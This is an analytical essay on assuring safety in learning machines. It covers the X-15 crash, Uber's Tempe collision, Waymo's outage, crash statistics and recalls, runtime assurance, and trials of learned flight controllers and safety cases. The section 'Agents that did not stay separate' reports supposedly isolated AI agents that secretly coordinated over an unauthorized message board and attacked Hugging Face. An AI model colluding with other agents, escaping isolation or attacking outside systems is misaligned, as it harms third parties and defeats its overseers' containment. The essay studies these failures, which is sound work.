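Dydek and colleagues asked whether a modern adaptive controller would have handled the fault. They simulated the electrical fault as an 80% loss of effectiveness in one control surface, and their model of the MH-96 reproduced the drift, the spin and the oscillation. It did not reproduce Adams's recovery from the spin, and they attributed that recovery to piloting techniques outside the model. They then designed a replacement that combines a conventional controller, with gains calculated in advance for different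 flight conditions, and an adaptive part that accounts for the limits of the actuators. When a surface reaches its limit, the adaptive part subtracts the resulting error so that it does not learn from it. This controller completed the manoeuvre with the same simulated fault. Their 2010 article, *Adaptive Control and the NASA X-15-3 Flight Revisited*, presents a similar design based on a Lyapunov function.

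Dydek and colleagues concluded from the simulation that every flight in the programme would have ended safely with such controllers. That conclusion is too strong, because they chose the size of the fault themselves and modelled the pilot as a simple control loop, which leaves out the possibility of a pilot misreading an instrument.

Their result does suggest that replacing a bad adaptive rule with a better one can fix the problem. Jeb Orr, who worked on NASA's later analysis, adds that describing function analysis, a pencil-and-paper technique from the early twentieth century, explains the oscillation, and that designers who relied only on simulation might have missed it. NASA later used adaptive control in its Space Launch System rocket, where the adaptive part adjusts a fixed-gain controller instead of replacing it.

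### Tempe, March 2018

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo with an experimental self-driving system built by Uber hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was walking a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The main source on the crash is the US National Transportation Safety Board's final report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

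The car's radar detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, when the car was 110 metres away and travelling at about 44 mph. Braking at 7 metres per second squared, it could have stopped in about 28 metres. The car tracked her until the crash, but its software never classified her as a pedestrian. It first classified her as a vehicle, then switched several times between "vehicle" and "other", and later classified her as a bicycle part of the time.

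A program can use the past positions of a person walking across a road at a steady pace to work out where she will be in three seconds, even if its label for her keeps changing. The NTSB found that Uber's software discarded those positions each time the label changed and started again from a single position. It then relied on assumptions attached to the label. It treated an "other" object as stationary and predicted that a vehicle in the next lane would continue along that lane, so neither label led it to predict that the pedestrian would cross in front of the car.

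Even if the system had correctly labelled Herzberg as a pedestrian, it might not have predicted that she would cross the road. It could predict that a pedestrian would cross at a crossing, but its design "did not include a consideration for jaywalking pedestrians", according to the NTSB, quoted in Fortune (2019). Herzberg was 360 feet from the nearest crossing, and Streetsblog (2019) reports that people had crossed on that stretch before.

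The software detected the imminent collision 1.2 seconds before impact, when the car was about 24 metres away and could no longer stop in time. Uber had programmed it to delay braking for one second in an emergency, so that false alarms would not cause violent braking. Volvo's own emergency braking was switched off whenever Uber's computer drove.

Uber relied on a human operator for all of this. She had been in charge of the car for about 19 minutes and was looking down towards her phone. The NTSB named her failure to watch the road as the probable cause and criticized Uber's safety management. Five months earlier, Uber had cut the operators in each car from two to one, and it had no formal safety plan.

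The unstable labels are typical of a trained classifier, so learning probably caused the first fault. People wrote the other faults: the rule that discarded the motion history, the assumption about crossings and the one-second delay. A failure analysis like TRW's could have caught the worst of these by injecting a changing label as one of the failures. Uber later told the NTSB that its revised software would have identified Herzberg and started braking more than four seconds before the impact. This is Uber's own claim, but it is plausible because four seconds before impact the car still had almost 80 metres to stop.

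### One power cut, many stopped taxis

Driverless taxis have no operator in the front seat, but they can send requests for help to remote staff. On 20 December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco affected as many as 130,000 customers and put out traffic lights across the city. Waymo's taxis stopped in the middle of streets with their hazard lights flashing (Bloomberg Government, *Waymos Froze, Blocked Traffic During San Francisco Power Outage*, 2025).

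Waymo's software treats a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, which is also the usual rule for human drivers. According to Waymo (2025), its taxis got through more than 7,000 dark signals that day. Occasionally, a taxi sends staff a request to confirm that it is safe to go. Waymo had introduced these checks as a precaution when it had few cars. During the outage, so many taxis sent requests at once that a backlog formed, and some of them blocked traffic while they waited for a reply. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) notes that mobile phone networks, which the taxis need to reach staff, also failed.

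Such a backlog can grow quickly. Suppose that 1,000 taxis each send a request for a check once every two hours, which makes 500 requests an hour. Each check takes 30 seconds, so ten members of staff can answer 1,200 requests an hour. If the taxis' difficulties were unrelated, even an hour with 600 requests would be very rare. Now suppose that a power cut makes every taxi send two requests an hour. The staff receive 2,000 requests an hour, and after 30 minutes 400 are waiting, so the next taxi to send a request has to wait 20 minutes.

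According to a commentary from Stanford's Center for Internet and Society, some of Waymo's waiting taxis were also blocking others, so staff might have had to move particular cars first. Moving cars in a set order is difficult for an operator whose procedures treat each car separately.

Philip Koopman, a self-driving safety expert at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that the cars' software did not appear to have failed and called the event an "operational management failure". Nothing published suggests that learning caused it either. The failed assumption was that taxis would need help at different times. Aircraft engineers have long had methods for finding this kind of common cause, such as a shared power supply. During the outage, Waymo told its fleet to pull over and brought the cars back to their depots in waves. It then updated the software to give its taxis information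 about regional power cuts and let them proceed more decisively, according to Smart Cities Dive.

### Agents that did not stay separate

A taxi operator knows that its cars will meet, but systems that are meant to be isolated can also interact. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking ability of many software agents, each supposedly isolated from the rest. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that the agents had communicated through an unauthorized shared message board and had coordinated an attack lasting several days on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages, according to *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (Axios, 2026). They had become a federation that no engineer designed, so any safety argument that considered them one at a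 time no longer applied.

Weak isolation is a conventional security failure that engineers can correct by conventional means. But no programmer wrote an instruction to cooperate, so the agents' use of that weakness has to come from training in some way. This makes learning a larger part of the cause than in any of the vehicle accidents, and it makes the cause harder to find. Barshi and colleagues could explain the X-15's last minutes decades later from telemetry and the design of the controller. Wijk and colleagues had six days at OpenAI's offices. According to The Decoder, METR, the research organization that employs Wijk and Cotra, says that to explain why trained agents behaved as they did, investigators would need to rerun the models, search the training data for similar incidents and perhaps retrain with parts of the data removed.

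### One fatal flight in 65

Accidents like these support only limited conclusions. *A Comprehensive Analysis of the X-15 Flight 3-65 Accident* (Dennehy, Orr et al., 2014) describes the loss of the X-15-3 as the only aerospace flight accident in which a crew died on a vehicle with an adaptive flight controller. The two X-15s without that controller, the MH-96, had no fatal accident. But the X-15-3 made 65 of the programme's 199 flights, so if every flight had carried the same risk, the single fatal accident would still have had about a one in three chance of happening to that aircraft.

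One death in 65 flights also leaves the underlying rate almost unknown. The 95% confidence interval runs from 1 death in 2,600 flights to 1 in 12, a factor of about 200. Investigators know what the control surfaces did in the last 17 seconds, but that does not narrow the estimated risk of flying with an MH-96.

The difficulty is even greater for the Tempe crash, which the NTSB investigated because somebody died. The many times Uber's software discarded a pedestrian's motion history without causing harm led to no report. An investigation is still useful, because any developer who reads about this flaw can check their own tracker for it in an afternoon, however rarely it would cause a crash.

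### Waymo's 271 million miles

The largest record of a learning autonomous machine in public service comes from Waymo, whose taxis drove 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026. The company compares their crashes, regardless of who was at fault, with those that average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas.

| Outcome of the crash | Expected with human drivers | Waymo | Reduction | 95% confidence interval |
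|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% | 85% to 99% |
| Airbag fired in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% | 77% to 85% |
| Any reported injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% | 79% to 85% |
| Injury to a pedestrian | 93 | 7 | 93% | 85% to 97% |

The counts for the first three outcomes follow from Waymo's published reductions. The intervals around those counts use the exact Poisson method that Waymo applies to its own crash rates, with the human rate treated as exactly known. They account for random variation in the counts but not for a badly chosen human benchmark.

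Waymo's benchmark comes from police records of crashes involving passenger vehicles in the counties where it operates, excluding freeways. The company gives more weight to the districts where its taxis drive most, because dense areas have more crashes. It does not adjust for the time of day. Human drivers fail to report many crashes to the police, whereas Waymo must report even minor ones to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety regulator. For crashes with any injury, Waymo therefore raises the human rate, assuming that 32% go unreported. Without that correction, its reported reduction in these crashes compared with human drivers would fall from 82% to about 74%. The figures for airbags and serious injuries are not corrected this way, which probably makes them less favourable to Waymo.

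The choice of "average human drivers" as the benchmark matters more, because that average includes drunk, tired and distracted people in old cars. Waymo says that it aims to measure the effect on roads as they are, and that nobody has good figures for how far sober, attentive people drive. Both points are reasonable, but a passenger choosing between Waymo and a careful taxi driver would still want a comparison with sober, attentive drivers, which would presumably show a smaller benefit.

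Waymo's employees do most of this research, but they have published the methods in peer-reviewed journals, and the company releases the data needed to repeat the calculations. Quartz (2026) reports analysts' objection that the taxis drive only on urban roads that Waymo has mapped in advance. Hawkins (2026), in *Waymo hits 170 million miles while avoiding serious mayhem*, reports that some safety advocates consider the data incomplete. One gap is that Waymo counts an injury as serious only if a police report confirms it, and marks the case "unknown" when it cannot obtain the report in time. Only three crashes are confirmed as serious, so confirming three more would lower the reduction from 95% to 90%.

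None of these objections comes close to removing the difference. The human rate of serious crashes would have to be overstated more than sixfold before chance could explain what remained. Waymo's taxis rely heavily on trained networks that nobody can trace to requirements or prove correct, so the record is strong evidence against any claim that such machines must be dangerous. It is weaker evidence about deaths, which Waymo does not separate from serious injuries. The total distance is close to the 275 million miles that Kalra and Paddock calculated a car would need to drive to show that it matches the human death rate, but their figure assumes that nobody dies and that the car stays the same throughout.

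The comparison also leaves out harm that involves no contact with the taxi. To match the way police records count vehicles, Waymo excludes crashes in which nothing touched its taxi, even if the taxi may have contributed. The figures also do not include a taxi that blocks a fire engine during a power cut or one that drives past a school bus while children are getting off.

### Corrections after release

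American drivers must stop for a school bus that has its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. In the autumn of 2025, Waymo's taxis repeatedly failed to stay stopped. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), taxis that had stopped or were stopping for a bus moved off while its lights were still flashing or its arm was still out. CBT News describes one incident in which a taxi moved off while a student who had just crossed in front of it was still in the road.

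The taxis stopped or began to stop for the bus, so they had evidently detected it, and the error was probably in the decision to set off again. It is unclear from NHTSA's account whether that decision came from training or from a programmed rule.

Waymo corrected the fault with a recall, which for its taxis means a formal notice to the regulator and a software update. The dates show both the strength and the weakness of this method:

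| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 20 August 2025 | Waymo issues the first release that the recall covers |
| 22 September | A taxi fails to remain stopped for a school bus in Atlanta |
| 17 October | NHTSA opens an inquiry |
| 5 November | Waymo issues a corrected release |
| 17 November | All 3,067 affected vehicles have the correction |
| 1 December | A further incident occurs in Austin |
| 10 December | Waymo files the recall |
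| 12 and 14 January 2026 | More incidents occur in Austin |

Waymo updated all 3,067 affected taxis within 12 days of releasing the corrected software. A conventional carmaker has to persuade thousands of owners to visit a garage, and some never do. Correcting a bad habit in as many human drivers would also take longer than 12 days.

The correction missed some cases, and Waymo had to find that out on the road. The Austin school district reported 19 illegal passings, and Transport Topics' *3,000 Waymo Taxis Recalled After School Bus Passing Problems* quotes the district's complaint that five of them came after a letter in which Waymo offered reassurance about its updates. The NTSB began its own investigation after the incidents in January.

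According to *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Recalled After School Bus Violations*, the recall covers only software from the August release onwards. This suggests that an update introduced the fault or made it worse, as engineers would expect from the experiments on retrained networks. The miles driven before August therefore provide no evidence about this behaviour, and Waymo's peer-reviewed comparison of 56.7 million miles, published earlier in 2025, came entirely from older software. Because every taxi receives the same release, the fault reached thousands of vehicles at once.

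Two later recalls concern road conditions more than updates. In May 2026, Waymo told NHTSA that on faster roads its taxis might slow down for a flooded lane but not stop, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). The company had then given the fleet only an interim remedy. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), filed in July, describes taxis that might drive at speed into freeway construction zones, either because they failed to recognize the zone or because they gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards. The human benchmark in Waymo's comparison excludes freeways, so even a perfect result would not have covered this fault.

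### The next release and the next city

Waymo now drives far enough to learn something about each version before replacing it. Waymo (2026) had reported just over 220 million miles to the end of March, so its taxis covered about 51 million miles in the following three months, or 17 million a month. At the record's average rate, they would have about 11 crashes with a reported injury each month. If a new release doubled that number, the company would probably notice within a month.

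Serious crashes are much harder to monitor. The average rate is about one per 90 million miles, so Waymo should expect one roughly every five months. If a new release made them five times as frequent, there would still be a 39% chance of a month without any. That release would be much less safe than its predecessor, though still safer than the human average, and Waymo could replace it before anyone knew it was worse.

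A new city raises a similar problem, because the roads and the human drivers differ. By Waymo's figures, human drivers in San Francisco have almost four times as many serious crashes per mile as those in Phoenix. The taxis had 90% fewer injury crashes than human drivers in San Francisco but only 65% fewer in Los Angeles, where the taxis' injury rate was the highest of the five areas.

Waymo has had no serious crashes in Atlanta, which it reports as a 100% reduction. But it has driven only 8.6 million miles there, and human drivers would have had about two serious crashes over that distance. A taxi as dangerous as a human driver would have had a 15% chance of having none. The evidence from Atlanta is already convincing for crashes causing injuries of any severity, of which Waymo has had about seven, compared with 56 for human drivers. Waymo (2025) had left Atlanta out of its comparison the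 previous September because its taxis had driven too few miles there.

Good results in five areas are some reason to expect a good result in a sixth. The rule that Littlewood and Strigini applied to past products gives a 6/7 probability of success on the next attempt after five successes out of five. Even that figure depends on the sixth area coming from the same mix as the others, and none of the five has appreciable snow. In Minneapolis or Toronto, the taxis would drive in snowy conditions that neither their crash record nor the human benchmark covers.

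## Trials of adapted methods

Waymo can't prove before a release that its taxis will handle every flooded lane or snowy street, but engineers can limit the harm an unproven controller can do. One way is runtime assurance, in which a trusted monitor switches from the untrusted controller to a simpler trusted one when the machine nears a safety limit. Engineers have tried this on real aircraft. Others have taken learned components through aviation's approval steps or written safety cases for them. These attempts are the hardest test of the claim that embedded systems engineering does not transfer.

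### A fast program and a slow one

Runtime assurance predates driverless taxis. Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi wanted to let factories replace control software without having to trust the new version (*A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems*, 1995). Lui Sha gave the general argument in *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity* (2001), and the design became known as Simplex.

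Sorting a list shows the principle. Suppose a company has a fast sorting program that nobody has proved correct. A short checker reads through the program's output. If items are missing or out of order, or if the program takes too long, a slower program that has been proved correct sorts the list instead. The final list is correct regardless of how the fast program works.

A physical machine is harder to protect, because nobody can discard a bad command once the machine has moved. The switch has to happen before the damage, so a Simplex controller works like this:

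1. Engineers build a complex controller that performs well and a simple one that they can verify.
2. They calculate the recoverable region, meaning all the states from which the simple controller can still keep the machine safe.
3. In each cycle, the complex controller proposes a command.
4. A monitor works out where that command could take the machine before the next cycle.
5. If every possible result lies inside the recoverable region, the command goes through. Otherwise the simple controller takes over.
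6. When the machine is well inside the region again, the complex controller can have it back.

Boeing's 777 similarly pairs a sophisticated new flight controller with a backup based on the older 747's. Sifakis and Harel write that Simplex shuts the system down when it detects a hazard, and that runtime assurance improves on it by keeping a minimal service going. But Crenshaw (2008), whose dissertation Sha supervised, describes Simplex as switching between two working controllers, which is what an aircraft needs.

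Sha's case for the design was partly about money. *Simplicity to Control Complexity*, a set of course slides based on his, uses the standard formula for the chance of running for a time *t* without failure, e^(−λ*t*). Sha assumed that the failure rate λ rises with a program's complexity and falls with the effort that engineers put into it. Take λ as complexity divided by effort, give the complex controller a complexity of 10 and the simple one a complexity of 1, and let the team have 100 units of effort for a mission of length 1:

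| How the team spends its effort | Chance of completing the mission |
|---|---|
| All of it on one complex controller | 90% |
| A third on each of three complex versions that vote | 83% |
| Half on a complex controller, half on a simple fallback | 99.6% |

The numbers are invented, but they show why Sha preferred a simple fallback to several complex versions. The second row favors the complex versions by assuming that they fail independently, which Knight and Leveson's experiment had shown to be too optimistic. The third row also assumes independent failures, and a monitor that never fails and always switches in time.

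### The latest safe moment to brake

How early "in time" is depends on the machine. Suppose a car is travelling at 15 metres per second (54 km/h) towards a stationary obstacle. An untrusted planner controls its speed, and the trusted fallback can only brake, at 7 metres per second squared. The brakes take 0.3 seconds to respond. From the moment the fallback takes over, the car needs

*vt* + *v*²/2*a* = 15 × 0.3 + 15²/14 = 20.6 metres

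to stop. A monitor that waits for this distance will sometimes be too late. If it checks every 0.1 seconds, it may find the obstacle 20.7 metres away, allow the planner to continue, and check again only when the car is 1.5 metres closer. The planner might also be accelerating, say at *b* = 3 metres per second squared, until the brakes respond. With *T* = 0.4 seconds for one checking interval plus the brake delay, the switching distance becomes

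*d* = *vT* + *bT*²/2 + (*v* + *bT*)²/2*a* = 25 metres.

If the obstacle is any closer than that, the monitor has to switch immediately. The table shows what happens if it switches later, for a car that was holding a steady speed:

| Distance at the switch | Result |
|---|---|
| 25 metres | Stops with 4.4 metres to spare |
| 20 metres | Hits the obstacle at 10 km/h |
| 15 metres | Hits it at 32 km/h |
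| 10 metres | Hits it at 44 km/h |

The car covers 5 metres in a third of a second, so small delays matter a great deal. Sifakis and Harel therefore stress that the monitor's designers must understand the machine's physics well enough to anticipate a hazard rather than only detect it.

Setting the switching distance also requires knowing how much grip the road gives. If rain reduces the braking to 4 metres per second squared, the switching distance rises to 39 metres, and a car that still switched at 25 metres would hit the obstacle at 28 km/h. Engineers could use 39 metres in all weather, but the fallback would then often interrupt safe driving on dry days.

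The calculation allows for any command that the engine can carry out, however the planner works. Unlike a test record or a proof about the network, it therefore remains valid after the developer retrains the planner, and even if the planner learns in service.

### When the monitor needs a pedestrian detector

The calculation depends on the distance to the obstacle. In a city, the obstacle may be a pedestrian, and the car may have only a learned detector to find her. If the planner and the monitor share that detector and it misses her, the monitor's calculation is correct for an empty road, so it does not trigger braking. If the detector first detects her at 18 metres, the fallback brakes at once, but the car still hits her at 22 km/h.

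Engineers can allow for some errors. If they know that the detector overstates distances by at most 10%, they can have the monitor switch at a reported 27.5 metres instead of 25. They can't add a margin for a pedestrian the detector fails to report.

In a 2026 research agenda, Zheng and colleagues put a Simplex layer around large learned models. They want the detector to output, along with its label, an estimate of its uncertainty and the conditions under which its answer is reliable. When those conditions do not hold, it should output "unknown". This would prevent the monitor from acting on a guess as if it were a fact. But the monitor then needs a rule for responding to "unknown", because a car that brakes for every unfamiliar image will brake far too often.

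Another option is to give the monitor its own sensor. A radar can measure the distance to a parked lorry without any training. It is worse at telling a child from a metal drain cover, so its designers have to trade the risk of missing a child against the risk of braking for drain covers. Uber's test car in Tempe came with a similar separate safeguard, Volvo's emergency braking, but Uber had switched it off.

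Runtime assurance carries over well when conventional instruments can measure the quantities in the safety limit, such as height, speed or the position of a robot arm. When the limit concerns people in a street, the monitor has to solve part of the original problem itself. Its task is still easier than the planner's, because it only has to detect whether something is in the way.

### A network that learned in flight

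In early 2006, NASA began flying an F-15 with a neural network intended to help pilots control a damaged aircraft. The network changed its parameters 80 times a second during flight. A conventional controller compared the aircraft's motion with that of an ideal aircraft, and the network learned corrections that reduced the difference.

To simulate damage, a computer froze the left stabilator, one of the two moving tail surfaces that provide most of the pitch and roll control. When the pilot pulled the stick, the aircraft received only half the usual pitching force and rolled more than it pitched.

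Bosworth, in *F-15 IFCS*, describes the safeguards around the network. The learning program ran on a separate single-channel computer, while the control laws ran on four redundant channels. A "floating limiter" between them let the network's correction move freely only within a narrow window, and the window could move only slowly. The aircraft stopped using the correction if it stayed at the window's edge for too long or went outside a fixed range. Bosworth reports that turbulence and sensor noise did not harm the learning, and that the only safety disengagements followed very aggressive pilot inputs.

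The network was therefore safe to fly, but it didn't reliably help. Bosworth and Williams-Hayes, in *Flight Test Results from the NF-15B Intelligent Flight Control System (IFCS) Project*, had two pilots hold a close formation with another aircraft and rate the handling from 1 (best) to 10. Ratings below 4 count as satisfactory. Both pilots gave the undamaged aircraft a 2 for precise tracking. With the frozen stabilator, their ratings were:

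| Stabilator frozen at | Pilot A, no network | Pilot A, network | Pilot B, no network | Pilot B, network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Its normal position | 5, later 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 in pitch, 7 in roll |
| 2 degrees below | 3 | 2 | 3 | 4 in pitch, 7 in roll |
| 4 degrees below | 3 | 3 | 3 | 4 in pitch, 4 in roll |

Pilot A's improvement from 5 to 3 without the network shows that the pilots learned to fly the damaged aircraft themselves. This made the experiment difficult because it left the network little to improve. The pilots also began to move the stick diagonally without noticing, which changed the errors the network was learning from.

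Pilot B's two ratings of 7 came from a rolling oscillation in which his corrections made the motion worse. To find the cause, Bosworth and Williams-Hayes took the network's parameters from the end of each flight and held them constant in a model of the aircraft. This made the learned controller an ordinary linear system that they could study with conventional methods. They found that one parameter fed the rolling motion into the pitch control. A parameter in the roll network could have cancelled this side effect, and when they changed it from −0.15 to −0.50 in the model, the roll response returned to normal.

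The network had not made that change because engineers had given it dead zones, a safety measure to stop it learning from small errors. They set each dead zone at 120% of the errors they saw when an undamaged aircraft manoeuvred in a simulator. Formation flying mostly involves pitch, and the roll errors stayed inside the dead zone even during the oscillation.

Burken, Hanson and colleagues, in *Flight Test Comparison of Different Adaptive Augmentations of Fault Tolerant Control Laws*, traced the trouble to a signal delay and one of the network's inputs. The design had a Lyapunov proof that its errors and parameters would stay within limits, but signals took 50 to 63 milliseconds to pass between the network's computer and the flight computer. One of the network's inputs was also calculated from the error that drove its learning, so the matching parameter tended to grow in one direction and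 raise the gain. With the delay, a high gain caused oscillation, which increased the error and made the parameter grow faster still. Rohrs and colleagues had warned of almost exactly this problem in 1985, and the X-15's controller had also had problems at high gain.

The second network did not have that input. It also had a single dead zone for each axis and a term that made its parameters decay. Burken and colleagues reported that, in flight, it performed significantly better after a control-surface failure than either the first network or the controller without a network.

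NASA simulated the failures, kept the flights below the speed of sound, limited every parameter, and let the pilot return to the conventional controller. Within those restrictions, the F-15 is an example of a safety-critical machine that learned while in service. Nobody had to certify each state of the network, because the limiter applied the same restrictions to all of them.

### An F-16 with changing software

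The X-62A is a modified F-16 that the US Air Force long used to imitate the handling of other aircraft. Between December 2022 and September 2023, in a programme of the American defence research agency DARPA, learned agents flew it on 21 test flights, including mock dogfights against an F-16 with a human pilot. DARPA reported that the team changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software over those flights, and that the safety pilots on board never had to take over during the dogfights.

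A conventional aircraft project would struggle to make changes at that rate because each one needs an impact analysis and repeat verification. The X-62A team could move faster because flight safety did not depend on the latest agent alone. The agents had learned in simulation, and their commands passed through an existing control system that could return control to the safety pilot when the aircraft exceeded set limits. The dogfights also followed the training rules for human pilots, such as minimum distances between aircraft.

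The test conditions also helped. A test range has no pedestrians. The X-62A had no radar at the time, so the agents had to get the other aircraft's position over a data link and did not need a learned detector to find it in an image.

Even if all 21 flights had passed without an intervention, the true intervention rate could still be as high as one in eight flights, at 95% confidence. The trial therefore supports frequent software updates when a pilot and a set of limits serve as safeguards. It provides little evidence about whether the pilot could be removed safely, because the pilot also guarded against hazards that the limits did not cover.

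### Two exercises in certification

Dmitriev and colleagues showed that a frozen network could meet every objective at Level D of the aircraft software standard. In their 2023 study, *Runway Sign Classifier*, they and others then aimed for Level C with a system that detects and reads airport signs in camera images.

One trial used an old technique, redundancy. Aviation guidance allows developers to build a Level C function from two independent parts that each meet Level D. The trial used two dissimilar networks, so neither had to satisfy the Level C objectives that a single network cannot meet.

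As with separately written programs, a second network adds little safety if both fail on the same cases, such as faded signs or signs in low sun. Networks with different structures may still have learned from the same pictures, in which case both lack training on whatever those pictures leave out.

The task also suited the adapted methods unusually well. Airport signs follow international rules for colour and lettering, so engineers know far more about how a sign will look than how a pedestrian will. The networks were frozen after training, and the study went no higher than the level for failures of moderate severity.

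*Ergo, SMIRK Is Safe* (Borg and others, 2023) presents a complete safety case for the learned component of SMIRK, a pedestrian emergency braking system. SMIRK's radar finds objects ahead, and a neural network decides from camera images whether they are pedestrians. The safety case follows AMLAS, a method from the University of York that leads from the hazards of the whole vehicle to requirements for the network, then to requirements for its training data, and finally to tests. The team also added a detector for images unlike the training data, so that the system could ignore the network's answers about them.

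The team made the operational design domain very small so that they could complete the safety argument. SMIRK operates only in a simulator, on a straight country road in daylight with no other traffic. This excludes night, rain, crowds and parked vans, which are most of what makes pedestrians hard to detect. The team published the software along with the safety case, so anyone can look for missing hazards or weak tests. The exercise shows that the form of a safety case suits a learned detector, but not that anyone could gather enough evidence to make such a case for city driving.

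### A car that takes instructions

Newer driving systems make the domain larger again. A vision-language-action model takes camera images and written instructions, and produces driving commands and an explanation in words. *Safety Case Patterns for VLA-based driving systems* (Yu, Ishikawa and colleagues, 2026) presents a safety case for one of these models, SimLingo, which drives in the CARLA simulator.

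The new hazard is that a passenger may give the car a dangerous instruction, such as to reverse when a child is standing behind it or to speed up at a yellow light. The car should refuse these instructions but still obey reasonable ones, which it needs to reach its destination.

Yu and colleagues started from the car industry's usual hazard analysis. They listed five functions, such as processing the camera images and rejecting dangerous instructions, and nine situations, such as changing lanes, overtaking and reversing. They considered what would happen in each situation if a function failed, and scored the risk. They extended the usual analysis by also listing safe instructions, with the outcome that should follow when the car obeys. From this they made two reusable templates, one for arguing that a car rejects dangerous instructions and one for arguing that it accepts suitable ones.

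The old analysis works for the situations, because five functions and nine situations make only 45 combinations, but it works less well for the instructions, because people can phrase a request in any number of ways. An instruction such as "Overtake him" may also be safe when the passenger says it but dangerous two seconds later, when a car appears in the other lane. A developer could instead offer a menu of ten commands, all of which engineers could test, but the car would lose most of the flexibility that justified using a language model.

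The top claim of the safety case is that SimLingo is sufficiently safe in a simulator where the other vehicles and pedestrians behave randomly. Real pedestrians react to the car, and some will step out because they expect it to stop. So the templates are a useful list of what a developer would have to show, but they fall far short of showing it for a car on the road.

### How far to trust the learned part

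Researchers draw different lessons from this work. Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby draw the most conservative ones in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (2024). They argue that engineers must understand a critical component almost completely before relying on it, and that this is not feasible for a learned component. They would therefore trust learned components as little as possible and surround them with several layers of simpler guards, some of them conventional.

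This position has the best record in practice. The 777's backup controller, the F-15's limiter and the X-62A's limits all follow it. Bloomfield and Rushby accept that it is harder to apply on the road, where a guard usually needs some learned perception. For such guards, they suggest using diverse designs and dividing the operational design domain into very small ones, each simple enough to examine thoroughly. A guard for an empty motorway in daylight and a guard for a school street would then each need their own evidence. Using such guards to protect a city taxi is still mostly a proposal.

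Sifakis and Harel would let learned parts do more, in a hybrid design where neural networks handle perception and programmed modules make the decisions. The design has levels for short-, medium- and long-term goals so that engineers can verify each level separately. The car would also check its networks' output against stored knowledge. They mention a car that reportedly mistook the moon for a yellow traffic light. A programmed rule about where traffic lights can be would have prevented the error.

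Developers have built many vehicles that mix learned and programmed parts, including SMIRK and Uber's test car. The American standards institute NIST long ago proposed a three-level architecture for combining such parts in a disciplined way, but Sifakis and Harel know of no full application beyond modest demonstrations. The hard part is fitting the levels together, because a manoeuvre that requires acceleration may conflict with keeping a safe distance. For the complete vehicle, Sifakis and Harel see no realistic alternative to simulation and testing, but warn that a million simulated miles mean little unless somebody can explain how they relate to real ones. Car makers' move towards end-to-end networks also goes against their advice.

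Rueß proposes continuous assurance, and focuses more on when to judge the machine than on how to divide it. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) gives another reason to keep revising a safety case during operation. A company may build its product on someone else's language model, which the owner may update without notice, so that the safety case no longer matches the product. Lee and colleagues propose templates that connect each claim to measurements from the running system, so that a change in the measurements prompts a review of the argument. They illustrate the approach with software that evaluates bids for government contracts.

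Parts of continuous assurance already exist, such as the updated safety cases that UL 4600 requires and Waymo's published crash data. Counting how often a fallback controller intervenes could give an earlier warning than serious crashes do, if the monitor detects the hazards. Nobody has yet shown that a safety case automatically revised using such data can support a machine that learns while operating on public roads.

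*The Vision of Self-Evolving Computing Systems* (Weyns, Bäck and colleagues, 2022) proposes that systems do most of their own updating, without engineers. The imagined system would detect when it has left its operational domain, run experiments on a model of itself, and install new components from an online store. People would supply the components and set constraints.

Weyns and Andersson (2023), in *From Self-Adaptation to Self-Evolution Leveraging the Operational Design Domain*, explain how this differs from the adaptation that industry already uses. Their example is a network of battery-powered sensors that can deliver up to 30 packets of data a second. When interference increases, the network raises its transmission power, which shortens the life of its batteries from between five and eight years to as little as one. The designers planned for all of this. If the owner later wants 40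 packets a second, no existing setting will do, and the network has to acquire an ability that its designers did not give it. Weyns and Andersson write the result as

new domain = initial domain ∪ extension

and call their architecture explorative and partly speculative.

The formula describes an extension in which the system keeps everything it could do before. A programmed component may be extended this way, but retraining a network usually causes some negative flips, which are cases the old version handled correctly and the new one gets wrong. A self-evolving machine would therefore have to retest its old domain after every retraining. It would also rely on experiments with a model of itself, and such a model could omit details that matter in operation. The F-15's first network had a valid proof but still oscillated because of a delay of about a twentieth of a second.

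A fixed guard around the evolving part does not fully solve this, because its braking calculation, though valid for any planner, depends on the road. Suppose a taxi adds icy streets to its domain, where it can brake at only 1 metre per second squared. The monitor would have to switch at 137 metres instead of 25, so someone would have to change the one component that was meant to stay fixed.
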